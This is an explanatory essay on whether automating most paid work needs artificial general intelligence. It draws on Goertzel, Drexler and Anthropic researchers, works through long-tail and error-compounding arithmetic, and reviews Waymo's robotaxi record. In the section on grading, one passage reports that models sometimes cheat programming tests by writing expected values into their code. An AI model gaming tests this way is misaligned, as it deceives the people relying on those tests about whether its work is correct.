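# Does automating most paid work require artificial general intelligence, and how much depends on how fast society advances?

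## What is the disagreement, and what does each side mean by AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's. Researchers have used the term since the early 2000s, and several large companies now name AGI as their goal, but they do not agree on what would count as AGI. The disagreement matters for the future of work because people who expect machines to take over most paid jobs often assume AGI has to come first. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term, thinks AGI does not have to come first.

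Goertzel thinks most paid work consists of things people have done many times before, so a system with enough examples to learn from could do it without being generally intelligent. He has guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of jobs could be automated this way, Futurism reported. He makes an exception for original science and art. In a 2022 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, he named Richard Feynman, Albert Einstein, Jimi Hendrix and Henri Matisse as people whose work went well beyond anything before it, and he did not think a machine could get that far by studying surface patterns in earlier achievements. A third claim is that the speed at which society advances may matter more than either of these points. A system that learned from last year's work can do this year's as long as the two look alike, which depends on how fast new products, knowledge and ways of working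 appear.

### How a language model learns

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build them. The longest stage is pre-training, in which developers feed the model an enormous body of text, often with pictures and audio. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the model gave the actual next token probability *p*, the error at that point is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the average error. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised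 chips.

The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a model that will work with scans. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and developers reward the good ones and penalise the bad ones. People can judge the answers, but in mathematics and programming an automatic check can do so instead. This is somewhat relevant to the argument about AGI, because a model trained with such a check can find solutions that nobody had written down for it to copy.

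A model generalises when it does well on cases that were not in its training data, and every useful model does this to some extent. Weights & Biases reports that the OpenAI team that trained GPT-4.5 sees pre-training as a form of compression, because a model that predicts unseen text well must have found some structure in the text it has already processed. So language models do more than memorise, as Goertzel acknowledges. He told The Jim Rutt Show that calling them giant lookup tables was not quite right, but close enough to the truth to be funny.

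The dispute is about how far a system can go beyond what it has learned. In 2022, Goertzel gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold. It did well on proteins like those it had learned from and badly on "floppy" ones that change shape with their chemical surroundings. He said that fixing this would require people to supply more data or change the algorithm, and that they would have to retool it again for a long molecule from some alien chemistry. A human expert would at least try to work out how the alien molecule folds.

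François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles for testing machine reasoning, made the point more generally in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A program might file each example under a rough description and, when a new case arrives, return whatever is stored under the matching description. More examples fill more files, but they don't widen the range of cases each file covers, because the filing rule fixed that in advance. With enough data, such a program can become very skilled, but Chollet doesn't consider the skill evidence of intelligence, which he thinks lies in adapting to change and solving unfamiliar problems. An employer, though, may have no reason to care how the program became skilled, as long as new cases resemble the stored ones.

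### AGI as the ability to generalise

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology that few people noticed. According to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* (Kahn, 2026), Goertzel and some colleagues were later preparing a book about machines that could handle many kinds of problem, and wanted a name to distinguish them from the single-task programs of the day. Goertzel considered "real AI" and "strong AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed the same phrase as Gubrud without knowing of his paper. The book came out in 2005, and a conference series began in 2006.

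Gubrud described systems that reason with general knowledge and could also replace a human almost anywhere an operation needed one. These are different properties, but people have conflated them ever since. Goertzel defines AGI by the first. In *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, an Info-Tech Research Group interview given after the release of GPT-5, he said that AGI informally means being able to generalise about as well as people do, making leaps beyond what one has been taught. He added that a system that did 95 per cent of human jobs after being trained in each one might be hugely useful, but that this is a different concept.

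Goertzel's argument in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) depends mainly on a distinction between closed-scope and general systems. Narrow AI, the traditional opposite of AGI, is a program tied to a specific set of tasks, which a human usually has to reconfigure if the task or its setting changes even a little. Goertzel argues that language models are still narrow, even though a single model can draft a contract, explain a proof and translate a recipe, and its range is wider than any one person's knowledge. He calls such a system "closed-scope" because it can handle some of the tasks that people have given examples of on the internet but cannot carry what it has learned into very different settings. A general system can cope with problems its makers did not anticipate and can move knowledge from one field to another. It need not be unlimited, and Goertzel stresses that humans are far from maximally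 general too.

Goertzel was writing about the models of mid-2023, and some of his description is out of date. Developers now train models against automatic checkers as well as on internet text. In the later interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he pointed out that the leading systems had become composites, with a language model working alongside proof verifiers, code interpreters and searchable stores of documents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists what AI systems have since produced, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. The label "closed-scope" dates from 2023, and whether it still fits systems like these is a question of fact.

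Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" is that building broad systems that generalise well is a different kind of undertaking from building narrower ones, though he says AI researchers are nowhere near a consensus on it. If he is wrong and the difference is one of degree, the question becomes how much generalisation the work needs, rather than whether it needs AGI. That is a better question in either case, though it won't have a yes-or-no answer.

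### AGI as economic performance

The other common meaning comes from the companies. The charter that OpenAI published in 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without specifying how the systems do this. Kahn describes a cruder measure that the technology publication The Information uncovered in 2024. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *Our principles*, a more recent statement of OpenAI's aims, Altman (2026) keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term. Economists who model extreme automation sometimes use a stricter version of the charter's definition, in which AGI means machines that perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people.

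Under the charter's definition, automating most paid work requires AGI, because systems that do most paid work better than people count as AGI. (There is a small exception, since a firm may buy a machine that is slightly worse than its staff but far cheaper.) Under the stricter definition, it doesn't require AGI, because machines could do most work without being able to do all of it. Both answers follow from the definitions, not from any facts about machines. Only the generalisation sense leaves something to find out, so "AGI" without a qualifier has that sense from here on.

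*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also defines the term without reference to jobs, as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its method is based on the tests psychologists use on people and gives equal weight to ten abilities, including on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

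Those scores describe old models, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Such AI could arrive before or after AGI. They also describe how developers work around a missing ability, for instance by loading an entire codebase into a model's working memory because the model cannot retain what it learned yesterday. They see this as a contortion that hides a weakness and breaks down on tasks needing weeks of accumulated context. But it may be enough for a firm that wants its invoices processed.

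Two people could agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) assesses one claim under six approaches to AGI. The claim is that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it held only where AGI meant performance on tasks. It failed where AGI meant a profile of abilities or efficiency at learning new skills, and under the economic definitions it could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so this is more a demonstration than a test.

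Defining AGI by generalisation can also make the argument circular. If a machine takes over some task, a defender of Goertzel can always reply that the task never needed AGI. Goertzel calls a task "AGI-hard" if only a generally intelligent system could do it reliably, and he admitted on The Jim Rutt Show that educated people keep guessing wrong about which tasks those are. In 2022 he guessed that driving a car was probably not AGI-hard, although self-driving cars were still failing at odd left turns. He also guessed that fooling an ordinary person in a ten-minute chat was not AGI-hard, but that fooling an expert for two hours was. He allowed that no task people commonly do might be AGI-hard, without endorsing the idea. The claim that a task needs AGI is testable only if somebody judges how far the task lies from the training data before finding out whether the machine can do it.

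### Tasks, jobs and what has actually happened

"Most paid work" is also ambiguous, because it can mean most tasks or most jobs, which are bundles of tasks. RethinkX's *Myth* (2026), a think tank's article that makes the same claim as Goertzel about paid work, relies on this distinction. It argues that automating an economy requires machines that perform the specific valuable tasks, not a single machine that can do everything a person can. That is right, but the number of automated tasks is a poor guide to how many jobs will disappear.

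Anthropic notes in its March 2026 study of the labour market that AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. To use invented figures, if a teacher's 40-hour week contains ten kinds of task, and software can do six of them, which take up 12 hours, then software can do 60 per cent of the tasks and 30 per cent of the work by hours. It can do none of the jobs, because every class needs a teacher in the room. Some jobs may still be lost, since a school that uses the spare hours to give each teacher more classes needs fewer teachers.

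The share of economic value that is automated is another separate measure. The economist Pascual Restrepo (summarised in Fortune, 2026) distinguishes work that is essential for growth, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science, from work the economy could grow without, such as hospitality, design and customer support. In his framework, computers eventually do all the essential work, while people keep some of the rest because it is not worth the computing power. Many people could therefore still have jobs after everything that growth depends on had been automated.

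Finally, machines do not yet do every task they could do. Anthropic compared possible and actual use for around 800 American occupations. It measured possible use with older estimates, based on the models of early 2023, of whether a language model, sometimes with extra software, could make a task at least twice as fast. That is a lower bar than doing the task unaided. It measured actual use with records of how people use its own model, Claude, at work. It counted tasks in full if Claude carried them out automatically and by half if Claude only assisted, and weighted each task by the time it takes up in the job. If the imaginary teacher handed six hours of grading to Claude entirely and used it as an aid in six hours of lesson planning, the coverage of the job would be (6 + 3) ÷ 40, or 22.5 per cent.

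In computer and mathematical occupations, 94 per cent of tasks were rated as possible for a language model, and 33 per cent were covered in use. Both numbers are inexact, because models have improved a great deal since early 2023 and Claude's records leave out what people do with other companies' systems. Even so, some of the gap has little to do with intelligence. In the older estimates, authorising drug refills is well within a language model's reach. Anthropic agrees, but it had not observed Claude doing it. It says legal constraints, the need for particular software and the requirement that a human check the result are among the things that can hold up such a task.

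## Why might most paid work need no general intelligence?

Regulators and pharmacies decide whether a language model may authorise a drug refill, but whether it would need general intelligence to do so depends on what the work consists of. In his briefest statement of the argument, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* (2025), Goertzel says that most of what people do at work repeats something that somebody has already done and recorded on the internet, and that a system good enough at matching new cases to recorded ones can repeat it too.

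Goertzel called this "really clever nearest neighbor matching", after one of the simplest methods in machine learning. An insurer might have 100,000 settled claims, each described by numbers such as the age of the car and the cost of the repair. When a new claim arrives, a program finds the closest settled claim, at distance *d*, and pays the same amount. If the right payment never changes by more than *L* dollars per unit of distance, and the old payment was right, the error is at most *L* × *d*. Adding more settled claims shrinks *d* for ordinary accidents but does little for the first claim involving a new kind of vehicle, because no settled claim is close to it.

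Language models are subtler than this program. Goertzel said on The Jim Rutt Show in 2022 that they also take into account how patterns overlap and which ones have been useful in which contexts. But he thinks their knowledge is still a large collection of specific cases, which is most reliable for cases similar to those it contains.

The premise about work is both that it repeats and that somebody has recorded it. A hotel's night manager may deal with the same dozen problems every month without anyone writing down how. This work is repetitive enough for Goertzel's argument, but a system trained on the internet would have few examples of it.

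Goertzel also argued that a company with a successful business model often needs people to repeat well-understood operations and increase a number it already tracks, such as clicks on an advertisement. He had spent some years working with American military and intelligence agencies, and he said on The Jim Rutt Show that they wanted AI to obey doctrine, not to improvise. This is his impression, and the same agencies presumably also want somebody who can handle situations the doctrine doesn't cover. Still, it is plausible that most employers, most of the time, would not want an inventive machine.

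### The percentages

Goertzel gave no percentage in that interview. His guess of 80 per cent dates from 2023 and, as Futurism reported, referred to ChatGPT's successors over the next few years, not ChatGPT itself. By 2025 he had raised it to 95 per cent, for language models with "minor additions and tweaks". He called that figure a "big hand wavy figure". In another interview, John Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he gave 80, 90 and 95 per cent in one sentence.

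None of these numbers comes from a count of occupations. Goertzel's change from 80 to 95 per cent cuts the share of jobs left to people from a fifth to a twentieth, and he did not say what evidence led him to change it. It is probably best to read all the numbers as "most jobs, by a wide margin".

He has never said that AI could do every job this way. In 2022 he said that taking over every industry and making all human jobs obsolete would certainly need AGI. In ZDNET's *Future ChatGPT versions could replace a majority of work people do today*, he added a second exception, besides highly original work, for jobs that are essentially about human contact, such as teaching preschool. This exception has little to do with intelligence, because a parent who wants a person to look after a three-year-old may turn down an AGI too. So the share of jobs that people keep will be larger than the share that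 needs AGI.

### Why people misjudge AGI-hard tasks

Experts can easily misjudge which tasks are AGI-hard. Goertzel noted that the language models of 2023 could already do quite a few things that many experts had thought would require human-level general intelligence. Experts have also been wrong in the other direction, for instance by expecting self-driving cars too soon.

A machine trained on enough examples may be able to write a letter, plan a budget or calm an angry customer without general intelligence. One likely reason people assume otherwise is that they judge a task by how they do it themselves, and they use the same general-purpose mind for all three.

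Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, offered a related explanation in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025). He suspects that a lack of data is the main reason robots struggle to open a door, even though computers add huge numbers with ease. The internet holds vast amounts of computer code, but nobody has recorded people's everyday movements on a similar scale. The contrast is known as Moravec's paradox, and the usual explanation is that evolution refined human movement so thoroughly that people no longer notice how hard it is. If Douglas is right, the difficulty of a task for a machine depends a good deal on what data exist, and guesses based on how hard the task feels will often be wrong.

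Goertzel suggested that no common task requires artificial general intelligence. He could turn out to be right if anyone willing to assemble the training data and waste enough computing time could get a machine to master any such task. Even then, he said, general intelligence would matter for things that nobody has done a million times before.

Even if no single task needs AGI, a machine without AGI might still be unable to do all of the work, because choosing the tasks, collecting the examples and combining the parts is also work. Goertzel discusses WebAgent, a DeepMind system that combines two language models to fill in web forms. Engineers worked out that this combination would do the job, and Goertzel attributes the general intelligence involved to them rather than to the models.

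### Many specialised services

K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed handing that work to machines as well in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), starts from the observation that AI systems come out of research and development and then perform tasks for people. A translation system, for example, might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it would still only translate. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of such services could do whatever people want from AGI, without anyone building a single machine that acts as an independent agent.

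He described how the collection could work together using what he called a task space. Each task gets a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what sort of task it is: vision or language, a city street or a desert, a quick answer or a slow one. Each service gets a vector in the same space. A common measure of how well a task **t** fits a service **s** is cosine similarity,

(**t** · **s**) ÷ (|**t**| |**s**|),

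which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and usually close to 0 when their directions are random. The system sends each task to the service that scores highest. Drexler noted that the online retailer Alibaba was already matching products to customers by a search of this kind, with billions of items and customers. It is nearest-neighbour matching again, except that the program looks for the closest service instead of the closest recorded case.

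Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers a region of the space of tasks. Some tasks will fall into the gaps between tiles, and for those he proposed services that build other services. One system would train a new network for the task, which would take data, computing power and time at first. If that failed, a broader system that needs more resources would do AI research, trying out different network designs, training methods and datasets. A narrow service is then not much of a problem, because the collection can always make another.

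The tiles have turned out larger than Drexler's 2019 examples suggested. Those examples were separate networks for recognising faces, translating sentences and playing Go, whereas a single language model now covers many tasks. Drexler's model allows for this, since a tile can be any size.

Drexler supports only half of Goertzel's conclusion. He agrees that automating the economy does not require a single, humanlike machine, but he holds that a collection of services that can extend itself to new tasks already is general AI. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from the same year, he wrote that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI. If AGI means the ability to handle problems very different from those a system was built for, he seems to be right about the collection as a whole. Without the services that build other services, the collection would be a fixed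 catalogue, which is much closer to Goertzel's closed-scope system. That catalogue might be enough for most of today's paid work, but it could not add to itself when the work changed.

### Training on the work itself

Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken reached a conclusion much like Goertzel's, but for a different reason. In the interview with Patel in May 2025, Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled and the models had no general intelligence, we should expect AI to automate white-collar work within five years. He argued that the work is so valuable, and the data so easy to collect, that developers could afford to teach the model each task separately. Douglas agreed that the algorithms available then were sufficient, given enough of the right data. Neither expected a stall. Douglas and Bricken would collect whatever data is missing, including what the night manager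 knows, while Goertzel relies on what people have already put on the internet.

Both men work for a company that sells such models. Douglas has also invested in Mechanize, a firm that makes training environments for AI, according to the announcement that Zvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*. Their five-year prediction runs until 2030, so it is too early to judge it.

Developers can make data about work in several ways, and usually combine them. The most direct way is to record people working. Douglas talked about pre-training a model on every screen in America, so that it would learn what an accountant or a claims handler does, click by click. Developers can also simulate the workplace. Mechanize, for instance, was hiring engineers to build realistic virtual environments. A simulated accounts department might contain the usual software and made-up ledgers, and a model could make thousands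 of mistakes there without damaging real accounts.

A simulation is of little use for training unless something grades the result. Automatic tests do this for programming. Douglas suggested that longer projects can be easier to grade than short ones, since anyone can check whether a website stays up and whether people like it. But the model has to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reward. If a job takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes the job with probability *q*⁵⁰. That is about 0.5 per cent, or one success in 194 attempts, when *q* is 0.9, and about 60 per cent when *q* is 0.99. Recordings therefore matter even to a developer who plans to rely on trial and error, because they raise *q* enough for that method to work.

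Grading is the weak point of the plan. Douglas acknowledged that models sometimes cheat on programming tests by finding the expected values and writing them into the code. Human judges tend to prefer longer answers, and a user's thumbs-up can be a terrible guide to quality. No test exists for a great essay. Much white-collar work, such as advising a client or writing a tender, falls somewhere between a programming test and an essay, and it is unclear how well a grader would judge it.

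Douglas thinks the data and simulations cost a trivial amount compared with the salaries at stake. That is plausible for common tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50,000 people each earn $80,000 a year and spend a tenth of their time on some task. Employers then pay $400 million a year for that task. If the data and the simulation cost $20 million, employers would recover the money in under three weeks, leaving aside the cost of running the model. If only 40 people do the task, employers pay $320,000 a year for it, and recovering the $20 million would take more than 60 years. For small tasks, either the data must become much cheaper or the model must need much less of it. A model that could learn a new task from a few examples would be very valuable here, and that ability is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

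Patel had a different objection. Nobody had prevented him from using models to help run his podcast, but the models lost whatever they had learned when a session ended, whereas human employees improve over months of small corrections. He also wondered whether developers would need to build a special environment for every skill, which might take a decade.

Bricken replied that people need to be shown more than we tend to remember. Someone opening Photoshop for the first time will probably watch a demonstration. Douglas thought that written notes carried over between sessions might be enough, or that developers might have to adjust the model's weights for each user. At the time they had tried only the notes. Patel's objection also applies to Goertzel's argument, because almost any job involves learning how a particular workplace does things, and no general record will contain that.

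### Tasks that do not exist yet

Even if the plan works and somebody gathers good data on every task that people now do for pay, the resulting system will cover only the tasks that existed when the gathering stopped. Goertzel himself writes that the scope of a language model is tied to the state of human knowledge at the time of its training. Nobody a hundred years ago knew how to do many of the tasks that the internet now documents, and he expects the internet of fifty years from now to be full of things that we cannot conceive of. So even if most work each year repeats work that has already been recorded, a system trained this year may not be able to do most of the work in later years.

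The obvious way to handle new tasks is to keep gathering examples of them. People do each new task for a while, somebody records them, and the next version of the system takes it over. This cycle doesn't require AGI, but it will always require people to do each new task first. The number of people needed depends on how quickly new tasks appear and how long people have to do each one before there are enough examples.

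Drexler replies that machines could do the gathering too. A system that noticed a new task, found or produced examples of it and trained itself on them could keep up without human pioneers. But it would also be coping with problems its makers had not anticipated, which is how Goertzel describes general intelligence. Automation can therefore do without AGI if people keep pioneering new tasks, but replacing those people would take something like AGI. This is consistent with Goertzel's claim, which is only that AI could do most jobs without AGI, but it means that his figure of 95 per cent applies to the jobs of a particular time.

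Forecasts about automation can also differ because some people mean most work and others mean all of it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize spoke to Patel in 2025 about when AI would replace remote workers, and gave much later dates than Douglas and Bricken. Besiroglu pointed out that the answer depends on whether AI must do literally everything people can do remotely or only most things, and Erdil meant everything.

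### Generality as a by-product

A system trained on thousands of jobs might become general without anyone intending it. Bricken described some evidence for this in the interview with Patel. Small models use separate neurons for different languages, while larger ones increasingly represent an idea such as "large" or "hot" the same way in every language. In work on an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, his team trained a tool on text alone to find patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas. The pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge also became active when a colleague gave the model a photograph of the bridge. Bricken's explanation is that a model with too few parameters has to use them on particular facts and imitations, leaving no space for broader ideas.

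Goertzel said on The Jim Rutt Show that finding concise abstractions of one's experience is basically equivalent to being able to generalise to somewhat different domains, and that neural networks lack this ability. If larger models form more abstractions, then by his own standard they are becoming more general. In his 2023 paper, he acknowledges that language models sometimes learn abstract representations, and mentions one trained on the board game Othello, but he objects that they need a great deal of repetitive data to do it.

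This evidence is limited, however, because photographs of the bridge, sentences about it, and the French and English words for "large" were all common in the training data. Connecting them is useful, but it does not show whether the model could learn an occupation that nobody had recorded. Patel also cited a Tsinghua University study in which a model without reinforcement learning, given enough attempts, could answer questions as well as a version trained with it. This suggests that the extra training made good answers more likely without adding new ones. Douglas replied that the study had probably used little computing power for reinforcement learning, and that DeepMind's Go and chess programs had surpassed human play by learning from wins and losses. They did, but most jobs do not give a signal as clear as winning or losing a game.

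*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes François Chollet as saying that scaling up deep learning would keep bringing gains and could automate many jobs, but that "You're still not going to have intelligence." Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, argued in a passage quoted by Goertzel for building, from the start, a single system that can learn any of thousands of jobs, as people do, instead of a special-purpose system for each. He did not show that this was the only way to automate work. Developers have since built broad models and also trained them on particular tasks, so the two approaches have partly merged.

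If generality does come as a by-product, Goertzel could be right that most paid work does not need AGI, but it would make little practical difference because the system doing the work would be an AGI anyway. Counting the jobs a system could do would not show whether it was an AGI. A better test would be to leave a few occupations out of the training data, then give the system the manuals, a colleague to ask and a few weeks to learn, as a new employee would get. A closed-scope system should fail until somebody supplies examples from the occupation being tested. The test would be hard to run on a language model because its training data already includes something about almost every occupation.

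## How much of ordinary work is new to a trained system?

Leaving a whole occupation out of the training data is an extreme way to confront a system with something new, but workers often face new situations even in occupations that the data cover well. A hotel night manager who handles the same dozen problems every month will eventually have a burst pipe on the floor where a wedding party is staying, and dealing with it is part of his job. If such nights are common enough, a system that can only repeat recorded work can't replace him, even if his other nights are routine.

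### The long tail

Imagine ranking every situation that comes up in a job from the most common to the rarest. In many collections of this kind, such as the words in a long book, frequency falls off roughly as a power of the rank. The *k*-th most common situation then has probability

*p*(*k*) = *C* × *k*^(−*a*),

where *a* is greater than 1 and *C* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rare situations far down the list are the long tail, and *a* determines how much of the work they make up. When *a* is 2, everything beyond the hundredth situation adds up to 0.6 per cent of the work. When *a* is 1.2, it adds up to about 36 per cent, although each of those situations hardly ever happens.

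Now train a system on *n* examples drawn at random from the job. It has probably met any situation with a probability well above 1/*n* and probably missed any with a probability well below it. The boundary lies at the rank *K* where *C* × *K*^(−*a*) = 1/*n*, so *K* = (*Cn*)^(1/*a*). The share of the work beyond rank *K* shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−(*a*−1)). Putting the two together, the chance that the next situation is one the system has never seen falls roughly as

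*n*^(−(*a*−1)/*a*).

When *a* is 2, the exponent is −1/2, and a hundred times more data cuts the unseen share tenfold. When *a* is 1.2, the exponent is −1/6, and the same cut takes a million times more data. Working out the constants as well gives these unseen shares:

| Examples | *a* = 2 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.7% | 4.4% | 24% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 0.9% | 11% |
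| 100 million | 0.007% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10 billion | 0.0007% | 0.04% | 2.4% |

In a job where *a* is 1.2, a million training examples cover 89 per cent of what comes up, which fits Goertzel's picture of work as mostly repetition. But cutting the uncovered share from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent would take a trillion examples, more than any occupation has produced. So a job can be mostly repetitive even when no realistic amount of data would cover the rest of it. Finding *a* for a particular occupation would require a log of everything its workers deal with, which few employers keep.

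The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts a situation as new unless the system was trained on that exact situation, and real models generalise a little. If training on one situation lets a system handle *g* similar ones of about the same rarity, the effect is the same as having *g* times more data. A *g* of 100 helps a great deal when *a* is 2 but not much when *a* is 1.2. Generalising helps far more when rare situations are combinations of common ones. For example, burst pipes and weddings are both common in hotels, and a system that could combine what it had learned about each would not need an example of a pipe bursting during a wedding.

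In another respect the calculation is too optimistic. It assumes a fixed list of situations, whereas the list grows as work changes.

### Small errors in long tasks

A system also makes mistakes in situations it knows, and over a long task they add up. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step the chance is about 90 per cent, and at 99.99 per cent it is about 99 per cent. This compounding also makes long jobs hard to reward in training.

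The long tail makes this worse. Suppose each of the 100 steps involves a separate situation and the system fails at any that was not in its training examples. With a million examples, it finishes 93 per cent of its tasks if *a* is 2, but fewer than one in 100,000 if *a* is 1.2.

People make mistakes too. A bookkeeper who gets one entry in a hundred wrong would make an error in about two out of three 100-entry jobs if she never checked her work, but she goes back to look when the totals don't match. If she catches nine errors in ten, her uncorrected error rate is 0.1 per cent, and a 100-entry job comes out right about 90 per cent of the time. Catching errors therefore helps as much as making fewer of them, and a machine can do it wherever there is something to check against. Errors also tend to cluster in the hard cases, so more tasks are free of errors than the formula suggests. Compounding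 is a serious problem mainly where mistakes, such as a badly drafted contract clause, stay hidden until it is too late to fix them.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is a good test because Goertzel guessed that it did not require AGI before anyone knew the answer. He told The Jim Rutt Show in 2022 that even experts could not be sure. Bigger training sets and somewhat better neural networks might be enough, or cars might need human-level general intelligence. Left turns were hard because a driver has to edge into the intersection and wait for the right gap, and the possible situations were too varied for the training data of the time.

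Goertzel also said that the problem had turned out to be harder than Elon Musk and many others in the field expected. In April 2019, Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started autonomous rides only in 2025, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has got much further. Stumpf reported that in October 2026 it had roughly 4,000 cars, giving more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 American cities. A month earlier, Compton (2026) had counted 14 in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the state regulator's data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides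 Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

The cars are also safe. In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The human benchmarks cover surface streets but not freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. On those roads, a system that can only drive has a better safety record than human drivers, but the analysis doesn't show how well it would drive on unmapped roads.

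Waymo decides where its cars go, which lets it avoid many of the rare situations they would otherwise face. It enters a new city in stages, first with a specialist behind the wheel, then with only its own employees as passengers, and then with the public. In Dallas, it opened its service on city streets to everyone while it was still preparing to test driverless cars on the freeways. In late October 2026, it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Each expansion brings back some of the situations it had avoided, but only after the company has had a chance to prepare for them, whereas a person can drive from Dallas to Denver the day after getting a licence.

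Rare situations still cause trouble inside the boundaries. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) lists six recalls, which for Waymo are software changes. The earlier ones dealt with flooded roads, illegal behaviour around school buses, and low-speed collisions with gates, chains and telephone poles. None of these things would puzzle a human driver, and school buses are common.

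Waymo described the sixth case to the American road safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On six occasions in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Three days later, Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026) reported that Waymo had stopped all freeway rides and paused its whole Atlanta service while it worked on how its cars handled construction zones and flooded roads.

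By 29 June, all 3,871 affected cars had new software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it detected a possible one. Waymo told NHTSA that its return to the freeways began on 25 June, but Hubbard dates it to the end of July.

A person who mistakenly drove through a row of cones would probably not do it again. Correcting Waymo's cars took longer, because a committee had to review the events and engineers had to change the program. But once the fix was ready, every car in the fleet had it within two weeks, whereas a human driver's lesson stays with that driver.

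### People behind the cars

A Waymo car can request help from a person when its software is uncertain what to do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is a little over 2 per cent of the number of drivers needed to run every car at once. The figure excludes engineers and the depot staff who clean and charge the cars.

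Hubbard reports that remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about 4 times for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter. If more driving data were reducing how often the cars meet situations they can't handle, this rate should eventually fall, but two quarters are too few to tell, and the service was also expanding and changing. Cars sometimes request help only to confirm a choice they have already made, so a request doesn't always mean that the car couldn't handle the situation.

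A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a weakness in this arrangement. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But some cars sent requests for a person to confirm that this was safe, and so many requests arrived at once that they backed up. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the delays added to the congestion. A small team can handle rare cases that arrive one at a time, but not a rare event that affects the whole fleet at once. An insurer that left its unusual claims to three experienced people would have the same trouble if a hailstorm produced many of them at once.

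Remote staff can also give bad advice. Every company that Senator Ed Markey questioned told him that its cars would ignore dangerous instructions. Senator Markey's office (2026) thinks a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

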